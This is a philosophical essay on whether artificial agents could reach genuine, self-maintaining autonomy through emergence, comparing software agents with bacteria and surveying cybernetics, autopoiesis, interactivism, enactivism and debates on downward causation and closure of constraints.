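# Whether artificial agents can achieve genuine autonomy through emergence

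## What "genuine autonomy" means and why it is disputed for machines

Autonomy, from the Greek for "self" and "law", means self-government. Engineers usually call a machine autonomous when it carries out a task without a person directing each step. A smaller group of biologists, philosophers and cognitive scientists reserve the word for systems that produce and maintain themselves, as living things do, and so acquire their own standards for what counts as going well or badly. Some of them call only this kind "genuine" autonomy. Better performance on tasks does not settle whether a machine could have it, or whether it would have to emerge rather than come from a designer.

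### A software agent and a bacterium

Companies now sell software agents that write and repair computer programs. A person types a goal, such as finding out why a program crashes, and the agent reads files, changes code, runs tests and corrects its own errors. Some run for hours with nobody directing them.

A bacterium does far less than the software agent. It swims toward higher concentrations of sugar. The sugar feeds the chemical reactions that build its membrane, its enzymes and the motor that drives it through the water. If it fails to reach sugar for long enough, the reactions stop and it dies. When the software agent fails to find the bug, by contrast, its files stay on the same disk, in a building that people power, cool and repair.

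The software agent has *operational autonomy*, the capacity to carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction, whoever set the goals. The bacterium has *constitutive autonomy*: its own processes produce and maintain it, and thereby set its norms. The distinction goes back to *Autonomy* (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007), a review of how the word had been used by researchers in artificial life, the field that tries to build lifelike systems in software, robots and chemistry. The review uses "behavioral" instead of "operational", and its term is slightly wider because it also covers robust and flexible behaviour.

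Independent behaviour and self-maintaining organization can vary separately. In *Embodied cognition and circular causality*, Vernon, Lowe and colleagues (2015) draw them as the two axes of a plane, with a region at the bottom for systems that lack self-maintaining organization, however independently they behave. In organisms, each property supports the other. A cell must find food to keep rebuilding itself, and it can look for food only while it keeps rebuilding itself.

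Engineering definitions concern operational autonomy. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) describes autonomy in AI as the absence of direct, real-time human intervention, and cites a NASA definition of autonomy as the ability to function independently to achieve goals. Froese and his co-authors found looser uses of the word, which cover even a remotely controlled Mars rover, and somewhat stricter ones, such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks's use of it for robots with onboard power and computing. None of these definitions specifies where the goals must come from.

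Researchers can also measure operational autonomy by timing how long an agent works on its own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, worked on each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same job sooner.

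A better-known number, the "time horizon" in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the length of task a model is likely to complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR, the AI evaluation organization that published it, states that this is not the time an agent can act alone. Neither number is relevant to constitutive autonomy, because an agent that ran for a year without help would still be running on hardware it did nothing to produce or maintain.

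### Agents, norms and emergence

"Agent" can be defined loosely or strictly. For its measurements, Anthropic counts any AI system with tools that let it act, such as running code or sending messages, so Claude Code is an agent by that definition. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, requires an identifiable system that does something by itself, according to a goal or norm. Someone who jumps off a wall is acting, but someone blown off it by the wind is not. A person having an epileptic seizure is not acting either, because the movements start inside the body but serve no goal of the person's.

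A *norm* is a standard by which something can go well or badly. For example, a driver who does 70 where the limit is 50 has broken a norm. It must be possible to fail to meet a norm, but nothing can break a physical law such as gravity. This makes norms hard to place in a purely physical description of the world.

Some goals are *assigned* and others are *intrinsic*. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has an assigned goal. If the boiler breaks and the room drops to 5 degrees, the people in the house suffer, but the thermostat is unharmed. When the people shiver, they are serving an intrinsic goal, because shivering helps keep the body near a temperature that no one set and that the body needs to stay alive.

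*Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a related distinction between weak autonomy, which is choosing the means to goals that others supply, and strong autonomy, which is defining and revising one's own goals and values. Strong autonomy is not quite the same as having intrinsic norms, because it concerns who picks the goal rather than why success or failure should matter to the system at all. A software agent that chose its own projects would have moved some way toward strong autonomy, but theorists of constitutive autonomy would still ask what it stood to lose if every project failed.

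Their answer to why anything matters to a system starts from physics. A stone persists when left alone, but a candle flame exists only while wax vapour and oxygen flow in and heat and spent gas flow out. Physicists describe such a thing as *far from equilibrium*. The flame also helps sustain itself, since its heat melts and vaporizes the wax that feeds it. Barandiaran's examples include whirlpools and hurricanes, but he does not count any of these as agents, because a tornado, for instance, can do nothing to keep itself going when the weather changes. On his account, robots are closer to the stone. They channel energy to do work, but their order is durable and conservative, so a robot remains the same robot after being switched off overnight.

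*Emergence* is the appearance, in a whole, of a pattern or property that its parts do not have individually. In a traffic jam, for example, every car creeps forward while the jam itself may drift backward along the road. *Downward causation* is the influence of a whole, or of its organization, on the behaviour of its parts. A jam created by drivers braking, for instance, makes the next driver brake. A sceptic would reply that the next driver brakes because of the car in front, and that "jam" is a name for many such cases, not an additional cause. Defenders of theories of autonomy have to answer this objection, because they hold that an organism's organization governs what its parts do.

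They also require more than the kind of emergence seen in a traffic jam. Barandiaran distinguishes patterns that follow in a lawlike way from many interacting units, such as traffic jams, from *organizational emergence*, in which differentiated parts appear that together maintain the whole. No car in a jam has the job of maintaining the jam, but a cell's membrane and enzymes do different jobs, and each job helps keep the other going.

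### Three traditions

Three bodies of work supply most of the arguments.

Second-order cybernetics developed in the late 1960s and the 1970s around the physicist Heinz von Foerster. Earlier cybernetics had studied feedback and control in systems that an observer describes from outside. Von Foerster held that the description should include the observer, and he focused on systems whose operations act on themselves. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who had close ties to his circle, applied self-reference to biology with the concept of autopoiesis, the continual self-production of a living cell. In 1979 Varela extended the idea to autonomous systems in general, which he defined as systems whose processes act on one another in a closed network.

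The American psychologist and philosopher Mark Bickhard has developed interactivism since the 1970s. Its central claim is that function, representation and cognition arise in far-from-equilibrium systems that help to keep themselves in existence. Vernon and colleagues report the step that matters most for autonomy, from self-maintenance to recursive self-maintenance. A self-maintaining system contributes to the conditions it needs, and a recursively self-maintaining system switches between different ways of maintaining itself as conditions change.

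Enactive theory began with *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. Thompson, Ezequiel Di Paolo and others developed it in the 2000s. *On the Role of AI in the Ongoing Paradigm Shift* (Froese, 2007) gives the enactive definition of an autonomous agent as a precarious, self-producing network of processes that constitutes its own identity. Enactive theorists conclude that such a system has a point of view, because its surroundings are good or bad for its survival.

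### From autonomy to emergence

The three traditions differ in vocabulary and on many details, but the case against machine autonomy that one can draw from them runs through the same steps:

1. A system is autonomous only if it has norms of its own.
2. A system has norms of its own only if it maintains itself.
3. Self-maintenance of the right kind has to emerge from the system's own activity, and a designer cannot install it.

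A system whose designer has fixed all its parts and goals would then not be autonomous, however well it worked, but each step of this argument is disputed.

Much of robotics defines autonomy without requiring that an agent have norms of its own. The roboticist Randall Beer's definition, which Froese and colleagues quote, covers any embodied system designed to satisfy "internal or external goals" through its own actions. Stan Franklin, who describes an autonomous agent as a creature that furthers "its own agenda", extends the description to thermostats. Froese and his co-authors object that such requirements are so easy to meet that the concept risks becoming meaningless. Their objection is a fair reason to want a stricter definition, but it does not show that the definition must require intrinsic norms. It could instead require more flexibility or the ability to revise goals.

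The claim that having norms of one's own requires self-maintenance is more contentious, and most of the argument depends on it. The claim is appealing because it would allow norms to exist in nature without anyone setting them. For example, the reaction that supplies a cell's membrane material has a right speed, because at the wrong speed the membrane fails and all the cell's reactions stop, including that one. But moral philosophers have long explained self-government without mentioning self-maintenance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes individual autonomy as living by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own, free of manipulation. A hunger striker can be autonomous in that sense while acting against the body's maintenance.

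The biological argument also has a gap. That a process will stop under certain conditions is a physical fact, but concluding that stopping would be bad *for* the system requires a further premise. A flame also contributes to its own persistence, yet few people think that a draught wrongs or even harms it. Defenders answer by requiring more than persistence, such as differentiated parts that depend on one another or an ability to respond to threats. The question is then whether those additions produce a norm or only make the system more complicated.

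As for design, Barandiaran, following the philosophers John Collier and Cliff Hooker, holds that constraints imposed from outside fully determine a robot's organization, so it lacks a genuine source of autonomous agency. Froese makes a related complaint about evolutionary robotics, in which a program breeds robot controllers over many generations. The experimenter decides beforehand what counts as an individual, even though the behaviour may surprise everyone. Varela's definition of autonomy also excludes existing robots, but he did not think the obstacle was that people make them. He wrote in 1979 that if his account of living systems was right, it was apparent that "they could be made at will".

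The two positions are closer than they look, because a chemist who mixes ingredients and waits for self-producing droplets also designs the conditions, even though the reactions form the network and its boundary. The objection to design therefore applies fully only where the designer specifies the parts and the boundary directly, as with nearly every robot and program to date. Theorists also dispute whether a program could do what the reactions do, and several, including Varela in his later work, have denied that anything computational could be autopoietic.

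People who accept all three steps can still disagree about partial cases. Varela maintained that a system is either autopoietic or not. Bickhard treats autonomy as a matter of degree, because systems can contribute more or less to their own persistence. A robot that recharged itself and replaced its worn parts would have some autonomy on Bickhard's view, but Varela would not consider it autopoietic.

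### The word "genuine"

Reserving the word "genuine" for constitutive autonomy is a choice that depends on one's theory of autonomy. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) argues for this choice on the grounds that all machines, including robots with some autonomy of behaviour, bear the mark of an external designer, while an organism's concern about the world is its own. Even so, the paper puts "genuine" in quotation marks. An engineer could instead reserve the word for machines that work unaided, and a Kantian could reserve it for beings that act on principles they have given themselves.

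The choice of account affects whether current AI counts as an agent. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) describes a spectrum from permissive accounts, which attribute agency based on behaviour, to enactive accounts, which ground it in biological organization. At the strict end, he cites Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros, who conclude that current large language models are not agents. A permissive theorist could accept every fact they report about these models and still call the models agents.

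Froese saw a similar stalemate between rival theories of cognition, because each rests on premises that one is free to accept or reject, and argument alone will not persuade someone who rejects them. In the dispute over autonomy, both sides at least agree that the bacterium rebuilds itself and the software agent does not. They disagree about whether having norms, acting and finding things meaningful depend on that difference, or whether it is only a fact about how one kind of system stays in existence.

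## Self-reference and closure in second-order cybernetics

The proposal that norms could come from self-maintenance has roots in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Early cyberneticists explained purposeful behaviour by feedback, in which a sensor registers the effect of a motor or muscle and sends a signal that changes what the motor or muscle does next. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who named the field, observed that one can interpret the behaviour of such a system as directed toward a goal. In an engineered system, though, someone assigns the goal, such as a thermostat's setting of 20 degrees.

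### Bringing in the observer

In his essay collection *Understanding Understanding*, von Foerster (2003) calls the study of observed systems "first-order cybernetics" and the study of observing systems "second-order cybernetics". An engineer who says a thermostat is trying to keep the room warm has supplied its purpose. Second-order cybernetics also studies observers who state their own purposes, and von Foerster calls these observers autonomous.

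Von Foerster thought that science had to include the observer because nobody can describe anything without properties such as a language and a brain. Anyone who writes a theory of the brain uses a brain to do it, so a complete theory would have to account for its own writing. One of his examples is the sequence 8, 5, 4, 9, 1, 7, 6, 3, 2, 0, which looks random until one spells out the numerals in English, which puts them in alphabetical order. He concluded that observers invent order and disorder. The example supports a weaker conclusion, that how orderly something looks depends on the language used to describe it, because observers who use English can't choose the alphabetical order of its words.

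Including the engineer in the description makes clearer where the thermostat's goal came from, but it does not give the thermostat a goal of its own. Von Foerster required an autonomous system to regulate its own regulation. Pangaro (2010) illustrates the idea with a mouse. An inner loop steers the mouse toward cheese or away from a cat and corrects its course as it runs, while an outer loop switches between the two goals. Pangaro attributes the mouse's autonomy to the outer loop. But a programmable thermostat that drops from 20 degrees to 16 at night also has an outer loop, and a person wrote its schedule. Adding another loop to set the schedule would raise the same question about where that loop's goal came from.

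Von Foerster's solution was to let the loops act on each other, with none at the top. In his model of the nervous system, nerve signals move the muscles, and the movements change what the senses pick up. Nerve activity also acts on the pituitary gland, whose hormones change how the synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, pass signals on. The network therefore changes its own operating rules. The model describes a system with no outside controller, but it does not explain why one way of regulating would be better for the system than another. To address this, von Foerster postulated that the nervous system organizes itself to compute a stable reality.

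### Trivial and non-trivial machines

Von Foerster used an abstract kind of machine to explain why living things are hard to predict. A *trivial machine* always gives the same output for the same input. One can write it as y = f(x), where x is the input and y the output. A *non-trivial machine* also has an internal state, z, which affects the output and changes as the machine runs. It needs two rules:

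- y = F(x, z), which gives the output for the present input and state;
- z′ = G(x, z), which gives the next state.

If the input and output are one bit each, there are only four trivial machines. One copies its input, one reverses it, one always gives 0 and one always gives 1. Two trials, one with each input, are enough to tell which machine is in the box.

Adding one bit of internal state makes four combinations of input and state possible. F must assign an output of 0 or 1 to each combination, which allows 2⁴ = 16 tables. G must assign a next state to each, which allows another 16. Any F can go with any G, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 possible pairs. Some pairs behave alike, for example when they differ only in which state is called 0.

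A lamp with a push button is one of the 256 machines, since the same press turns it on or off depending on its state. Larger machines soon have too many possibilities for anyone to test. Von Foerster says his colleague Ross Ashby gave graduate students a box with four inputs, four outputs and four internal states, and they were still filling in tables at six the next morning. If each of those numbers counts possible values, there are 4³², or about 18 billion billion, pairs of tables. A tester who does not know how many states a machine has can never be sure that it will not do something new on the next trial.

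The machine is unpredictable only to someone who sees just its inputs and outputs. Anyone who has the two tables and the starting state can work out every step in advance. *Enigmatic mechanisms in defense of the capability to have new ideas* demonstrates that von Foerster's non-trivial machine has the same form as the Enigma cipher machine, and that it does not account for human spontaneity. An Enigma baffled eavesdroppers because its rotors moved with every keystroke, yet a receiver with the same settings could read the message. The Enigma had no goals of its own, so being hard to predict is not enough for autonomy. It may not be necessary either, since a bacterium would not lose its metabolism if a biologist learned to predict its every movement.

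### Eigenbehaviour

Machines that are hard to predict from outside can become regular when their outputs return as inputs. If each number in a sequence is half the previous number plus one, the sequence converges to 2 from any starting point. Starting from 4, it runs 3, 2.5, 2.25, 2.125, and starting from 1, it runs 1.5, 1.75, 1.875. A sequence that starts at 2 stays there, since half of 2, plus 1, is 2. Otherwise, each step halves the distance to 2, so after ten steps less than a thousandth of the original distance remains.

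Mathematicians call such a value a *fixed point*, and von Foerster called it an *eigenvalue*, from the German *eigen*, "own". He used *eigenbehaviour* for a pattern of behaviour that settles in the same way. Some repeated operations do not settle on a single value. Some alternate between two values, and repeated doubling moves every starting number except 0 further and further from 0.

Von Foerster applied the idea to perception in a 1976 paper for the psychologist Jean Piaget's eightieth birthday. A person handling a cup moves her fingers in response to what she feels and sees, and each movement changes what she feels and sees next. After a while, this loop of movement and sensation settles into a stable pattern, and further handling brings nothing unexpected. For von Foerster, the object "cup" is a token for that pattern. It counts as objective only when she also supposes that there are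 other people like herself, whose stable patterns fit with hers.

Although the sequence settles at 2 from any start, the world still affects the result by helping to determine the rule. Halving and adding three settles at 6, and if the amount added stands for how the cup pushes back, different cups will produce different fixed points. The settled value then carries information about the cup, at least for someone who knows the rest of the rule. But no result of the loop counts as an error. If a fault in the person's nerves shifted the fixed point from 2 to 6, the loop would settle at 6, as it would with a different cup.

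Stability does not supply norms either, as another of von Foerster's examples shows. He imagined an animal in a Y-shaped maze with eight internal states. In states 1 to 4 it turns left and gets a shock, and in states 5 to 8 it turns right and gets food. A shock moves it to the next state, while food leaves its state unchanged. An animal that starts in state 1 therefore gets four shocks and then always turns right. To an experimenter, it seems to have learned where the food is. But shocks drive the animal away only because von Foerster chose those rules for changing state. If food had changed its state and shocks had not, the same animal would have kept turning left and getting shocked indefinitely, and that behaviour would have been equally stable.

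### Autopoiesis and operational closure

The animal in the maze changes state, but its eight states and its table are there from the start. Maturana and Varela wanted to describe systems that make themselves. They called a system *autopoietic* if it is a network of processes that produces its own components, and those components keep the network going and form the boundary between the system and its surroundings. In *Autopoiesis*, Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974) presented living things as autopoietic systems and illustrated the idea with a computer simulation of a minimal case.

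The definition refers to relations among processes and leaves out any purpose. In the introduction to *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, his book with Varela, Maturana argues that purpose and function cannot characterize a living system because they always refer to something beyond it. The system's organization, meaning the relations that make it the kind of system it is, stays the same while its molecules come and go. Protevi, in an outline of the book, quotes the corresponding definition of autonomy, in which living systems maintain their identity "through the active compensation of deformations".

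Varela's broader definition of autonomous systems, from 1979, is based on organizational closure, which later writers often call *operational closure*. Villalobos and Ward (2015) list his three conditions in *Living Systems*. The system's processes must depend on one another for their generation and for their realization as a network, make the system a unit in whatever domain they exist, and determine how the system can interact with its environment. The definition requires neither chemical production nor a physical membrane, so nervous systems and immune systems can qualify. Partnerships can also qualify, such as the lichens Varela mentions in *The Creative Circle*, in which algae and fungi provide each other with the conditions they need. The unit disappears if they stop interacting.

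An autopoietic system is closed in the pattern of dependence among its processes, but it takes in energy and matter all the time. In 1959 von Foerster had argued, only half in jest, that there are no self-organizing systems, because a system can become more orderly only if its environment becomes less so.

A cell meets both definitions because its reactions make the membrane and enzymes that keep those reactions going. Its water and salts come from outside, so "produces its own components" has to mean the components that organize the cell. Some cells are harder to classify, such as a mature human red blood cell, which has lost its nucleus and can no longer make new proteins. It deteriorates over about four months, although the body keeps producing new ones.

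The thermostat is clearly not autopoietic, because neither the switch nor the boiler makes parts for the other. It also fails Varela's condition for operational closure, which requires processes to depend on one another for their generation, not just to affect one another. The boiler warms the room, the warmth opens the switch, and the open switch stops the boiler until the room cools. But if someone disconnects the switch, the boiler can still burn gas, and the switch can still open and close. Later theorists made it an explicit requirement that the processes depend on one another in this way, and named it precariousness. The thermostat compensates for disturbances to the room's temperature but does nothing to maintain itself. Keeping a variable within limits was also central to Ashby's cybernetics. In *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos consider the theoretical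 foundations of Ashby's cybernetics incompatible with those of autopoiesis.

A salt crystal growing in brine is neither autopoietic nor operationally closed, though it can look more lifelike than a thermostat because its surface provides the sites where new material attaches, and growth leads to more growth. The crystal does not make the ions that join it, and its boundary is just where the lattice ends. If it is removed from the brine and dried, it will keep its shape for years without needing any ongoing process.

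The firm is the hardest of these cases. It hires people but does not produce them, and its legal boundary depends on the state, so it is not autopoietic in the way a cell is. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this problem by treating communications, not people, as the components of social systems. Operational closure is easier to find in a firm. Sales pay wages, wages keep the staff, the staff make the goods, and the goods bring in sales. If any of these stops for long enough, the others stop as well. A cell's loop also runs through surroundings that the cell did not make, so the firm's dependence on customers and courts that would exist without it does not by itself rule out closure.

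Anyone who thinks operational closure is enough for a system to have its own norms should be prepared to say that a firm has them. Requiring autopoiesis avoids this conclusion but excludes nervous systems, which Varela wanted to include. Later biologists instead narrowed the definition to closure of constraints, in which the interdependent elements are structures that channel energy and matter. The choice of definition also matters for machines, because a robot assembled from bought parts cannot be autopoietic as it stands but might meet a broad enough definition of closure.

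### What closure leaves out

Closure explains how a cell stays the same cell while its molecules change, but not how a state of the cell could be *about* anything or how the cell could be mistaken. Suppose a bacterium swims toward a chemical that fits its sugar receptor but that it cannot digest. An observer will say that the bacterium mistook the chemical for food. Yet the receptor and the motor worked exactly as they do with sugar, and the network was just as closed, so the definition of closure gives no basis for calling one episode a success and the other an error.

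Maturana can accept this, because on his view the error exists only in the observer's description. He held that whatever happens in a system depends on the system's own structure, and that outside events merely trigger it. Pressing the button on a tape recorder, for instance, starts the music but does not determine which tune plays. The same is true of bacteria, so, as Villalobos and Ward point out, this cannot be what distinguishes living systems from machines. Maturana went further and wrote that for a living system operating as a closed system "there is no inside or outside". Only an observer divides the loop into an organism and an environment.

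Varela came to want more than this, and he could reply by appealing to *structural coupling*, Maturana's term for the history of interactions through which a system and its surroundings come to fit each other. A guitarist's fingertips, for example, grow calluses where the strings press. The strings trigger the change, but how skin grows determines what the change is, and the same pressure would only cut a groove in wax. On this reply, an organism can have a meaningful relation to the world without an inner picture of it. Varela (1997) held that closure creates a perspective from which interactions matter to the organism, and that this perspective is the source of meaning for all living things. Evan Thompson, whom Villalobos and Ward quote, applies the idea to sugar. Sucrose is a physical molecule whether or not anything eats it, but it is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use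 it.

Villalobos and Ward answer that selective coupling is far too common to show that something has value for a system. A candle flame keeps burning by reacting with oxygen, while nitrogen makes no difference to it, yet nobody concludes that oxygen has value from the flame's perspective. They add that a closed loop of sensing and moving has no direction. If movement affects sensation as much as sensation affects movement, nothing in the loop itself directs it toward the environment. They leave open the possibility that other grounds could justify talk of purposes in living things.

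Their flame example is a good objection to coupling alone, but a weaker one to coupling combined with autopoiesis, because a flame makes neither enzymes nor a membrane. A defender can say that sugar is good for the bacterium because the bacterium uses it to rebuild itself. That is a plausible account of *value*, if one grants that continuing to exist is good for the bacterium, but it does not explain *error*. A bacterium that follows the indigestible chemical may starve, which is bad for it on this account, but it can do so without any of its states being false. Its history of coupling explains why its receptor usually leads it to food, but does not make the receptor's state a claim about food that could be false, just as being made to fit a lock does not make a key a claim about the lock.

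In *The Emergence of Interactive Meaning Processes in Autonomous Systems* (2005), Argyris Arnellos, Thomas Spyrou and John Darzentas, systems researchers at the University of the Aegean, start from the widely shared view that autonomous intelligent action involves at least intentionality, representation, meaning and information. Closure alone accounts for a system that could have these properties, but not for the properties themselves. The three researchers see interactivism as a way to fill this gap. *Cybernetic embodiment and the role of autonomy in the design process* (2007) combines second-order cybernetics and closure with anticipation and representational content, and *Towards the naturalization of agency based on an interactivist account of autonomy* (2009) explicitly takes up Bickhard's theory.

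In interactivism, a system represents its surroundings by anticipating what will follow if it interacts with them in a certain way. This matters because an anticipation can be wrong. If a bacterium's swimming involved anticipating nourishment, and it found none, the anticipation would have been false whether or not a biologist was watching. If the failure then changed what the bacterium did next, the bacterium would have detected its own error.

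## Emergence and downward causation

If a failed anticipation changes where a bacterium swims next, then the bacterium's organization must affect what its molecules do. But those molecules follow the same physical laws as any others, and those laws alone seem to account for what the molecules do. How serious this problem is for a theory of autonomy depends on the kind of emergence the theory needs.

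### Weak and strong emergence

Bedau (2002), in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, distinguishes three kinds of emergence. *Nominal emergence* covers any property that a whole can have and its parts cannot. For example, a cup of water can be transparent, but a single water molecule cannot. In *weak emergence*, the property follows from the parts and their interactions, but in such a complicated way that one can derive it only by simulating the interactions step by step. *Strong emergence* requires the whole to have causal powers that do not follow from the powers of its parts.

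Bedau illustrates weak emergence with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It is a *cellular automaton*, an endless grid of square cells, each alive or dead, that all update together at each step according to a fixed rule. A living cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. In a vertical strip of three living cells, the top and bottom cells have one living neighbour each, so they die. The middle cell has two and survives, while the dead cells to its left and right have three each and come alive. The strip is now horizontal, and the next step makes it vertical again.

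The R pentomino, five living cells shaped roughly like an R, is much harder to predict. It expands, scatters debris and sends out moving patterns, and the only way to find out whether it will grow forever is to run it. It stops growing after 1,103 steps. Under a simpler rule that Bedau calls Spreading Life, a dead cell comes alive if any neighbour is alive, and living cells never die. A single living cell becomes a square 2n + 1 cells wide after n steps. This formula gives the square's width at any step without simulation, so its growth is not weakly emergent.

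Whether a property is weakly emergent depends on which derivations exist, even if no one has found them. On Bedau's definition, even a calculator far faster than any real computer would have to go through the R pentomino's steps one by one. He accepts that the boundary is not sharp, because properties differ in how much of the simulation one can skip.

Weakly emergent patterns can also have effects. A *glider* is a five-cell pattern that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps, and a *glider gun* is a larger pattern that keeps producing gliders. Bedau describes a gun that produces one every 46 steps. A particular cell in the gliders' path is alive for four steps as each glider passes, then dead for 42. Bedau counts this as downward causation because a large pattern causes changes in a single cell. No cell breaks the rule, since the gun itself consists of cells that follow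 it.

Strongly emergent powers would be brute facts that no account of a system's parts could explain. Bedau sees no evidence that they play any role in current science, though he allows that consciousness might involve them.

### What each tradition needs

Bedau's categories concern how the whole follows from its parts, while Barandiaran is more interested in what the parts do for the whole. He uses *structural emergence* for cases where parts of a certain type, under certain conditions, produce a pattern that follows a law, as when a liquid crystallizes or birds form a flock. In *organizational emergence*, differentiated parts maintain a particular individual, such as a single bacterium. Barandiaran regards the difference as a matter of degree. A severe thunderstorm, for example, can have distinct parts and a history of its own, but it soon dissipates and can adapt very little.

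A system can be emergent in both Bedau's sense and Barandiaran's. A living cell is weakly emergent if simulating its chemistry would reproduce it and no shorter method would. It is also organizationally emergent, because its parts keep replacing one another. A glider gun in the Game of Life is only weakly emergent. Its parts do different things, but they don't maintain one another, because nothing in the game wears out.

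Second-order cybernetics requires the least emergence. Von Foerster's eigenbehaviour does not require even weak emergence. For example, in the sequence that halves each number and adds one, the value after n steps from a starting number s is 2 + (s − 2)/2ⁿ, so its limit of 2 can be found without running the sequence. Autopoiesis requires organizational emergence, since the system's components must produce one another and a boundary. But Maturana attributed everything that happens in a system to its structure, so he did not need the whole to have causal powers beyond those of its components.

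Interactivism requires organization to have causal power. In Bickhard's account, norms and representations emerge from self-maintaining processes and affect what happens next, which would be impossible if only the smallest parts of a system could cause anything.

Enactive theory also depends on organizational emergence, and some of its defenders claim more than that. *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems* (Mossio, Bich and Moreno, 2013) quotes Evan Thompson's description of wholes whose relations "supersede or subsume" the independent existence of the parts. If he means that a molecule's own properties and its relations to other molecules no longer determine how it behaves in a cell, he is claiming strong emergence.

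### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that emergent properties cannot have causal powers of their own. Suppose that M is an emergent property of a bacterium, such as being organized in a way that sustains itself. P is the arrangement of molecules that gives the bacterium M, and X is a later physical event, such as one of its motors reversing. The argument then runs as follows:

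1. M depends on P. Any bacterium with exactly the same molecules in the same arrangement would also have M.
2. P is sufficient for X. If M is enough to bring about X, and P is enough for M, then P is enough to bring about X.
3. No event has two separate sufficient causes, apart from coincidences such as two bullets that hit a man at the same instant.
4. M is something distinct from P. Otherwise it would not be emergent in the sense Kim has in mind.

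P therefore does all the causing, which leaves nothing for M to cause. Kim holds that M also can't cause a later emergent property without causing physical events, because that property depends on an arrangement of molecules, and the only way to bring it about is to bring about the arrangement. So if emergent properties cause anything, they must do it by downward causation.

Kim objects to what he calls *reflexive* downward causation, in which a whole acts on its own parts. Other downward causation is uncontroversial, as when a rock breaks a window and a large object thereby breaks small molecular bonds. El-Hani and Queiroz (2005), in *Downward Determination*, explain the dilemma Kim poses for the reflexive kind. If the whole acts on its parts at the same moment that they make it what it is, it changes the conditions for its own existence, which looks circular. If the effect comes later,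 the circularity disappears, but the earlier arrangement of the parts was already sufficient for the later one.

If Kim is right, the statement that the bacterium changed course because it needed food is at best a convenient summary of what its molecules did. Finding food might still have been good for the bacterium, but that fact would have had no effect on where it swam.

### Whether organization can be a cause

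Bickhard and the philosopher Richard Campbell reply that Kim's argument relies on an outdated picture of matter, in which small particles do the causing and organization is only their arrangement. They argue that in modern physics the world consists of processes in fields, and that processes are organized at every scale, so if organization cannot have causal power, nothing can. They also warn that if there is no bottom level, Kim's reasoning implies that causal power always belongs to something smaller, and so there is no causation anywhere. According to Mossio and colleagues, Kim answers that physics does have a bottom level, the fundamental particles of its Standard Model.

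Bickhard and Campbell are right that one cannot deny an organization causal power merely because it is an organization. But Kim can accept this and count the relations among the molecules as part of the physical base P. The arrangement then has causal power, and the higher-level property M still adds nothing to it. Bickhard and Campbell's reply also applies to every organized process, from a flame to a power station, so it cannot show what is special about the organization of living things.

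Bedau instead denies that a weakly emergent cause is separate from its micro-level causes. A glider gun is nothing more than its cells and their successive changes, so the gun and the cells are not competing causes. The effects also come after the cause, which avoids circular causation. This is a good answer for weak emergence, but it gives up strong emergence, because on this view the whole has no power that its parts together lack.

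Another reply rejects the idea that an event can have only one sufficient cause. On an *interventionist* account of causation, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. Bedau's gliders show why the larger pattern can matter on this account. Suppose a gun fires six evenly spaced gliders, and an irregular mass of cells happens to emit six more. In both cases, we can trace each glider to earlier states of individual cells. But many changes to the first group of cells would make no difference to the stream, as long as they left a gun that fired the same gliders. We can therefore identify which changes would have mattered by describing the cells as a gun, but not by listing their states.

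A defender of Kim will object that nobody can change the gun without changing some cells, so no experiment can test the gun's influence separately. Interventionists can answer that we should hold other factors fixed only if they can vary separately, and a gun and its cells cannot. I think their account justifies calling the gun a cause, but it doesn't show that the gun contributes anything beyond what its cells do.

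The philosophers Carl Craver and William Bechtel doubt that a whole acts on its parts in any such case. When someone starts playing tennis, for example, her heart speeds up and her cells use glucose faster. Craver and Bechtel explain the apparent top-down causation by two ordinary relations: some parts of the body affect others, as nerves affect the heart, and all the parts together make up the player. On their view, the faster use of glucose is part of playing tennis, so it is not also an effect of it.

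### Closure of constraints

Mossio and colleagues accept most of this. For them, M is the arrangement of the parts, including all the relations among them, so it has exactly the same causal powers as the arrangement. Unlike Kim, they distinguish a property's *supervenience base* from its *emergence base*. The supervenience base is the arrangement that the property consists of. The emergence base is whatever that arrangement is new compared with, which might be a portion of it, the same parts before assembly, or its surroundings.

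A wheel can roll, but half a wheel or a heap of the same molecules cannot. The ability to roll is emergent relative to the half and the heap, even if an engineer could predict it from the properties of the molecules. It affects the road, but it is not a competing cause alongside the assembled molecules, because it consists in how they are assembled.

This is a consistent answer to Kim, but it makes emergence very common. The three philosophers acknowledge that every chemical bond counts as emergent on their definition. A bicycle and a robot also count. To separate organisms from machines, the philosophers need another idea, *closure of constraints*.

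A *constraint* is a structure that affects a process and stays the same while the process runs. Blood vessels, for instance, guide oxygen close to each cell, which would otherwise only diffuse. The vessels keep their form as the oxygen passes, so they are a constraint over that period, but over longer periods they deteriorate and need repair. A sloping board also constrains a ball that rolls down it, but the ball does nothing to maintain the board.

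A set of constraints has closure when each constraint depends on others in the set to maintain it. In a cell, enzymes speed up the reactions that supply material for the membrane, while the membrane controls which substances enter and keeps the enzymes together. Both deteriorate, and each can be replaced only while the other is working.

Some cycles lack closure in this sense. Water evaporates from the sea, forms clouds, falls as rain and runs back along rivers, but the clouds and rain are stages the water passes through. They do not act as constraints on one another, and conditions such as sunlight and the shape of the land come from outside the cycle.

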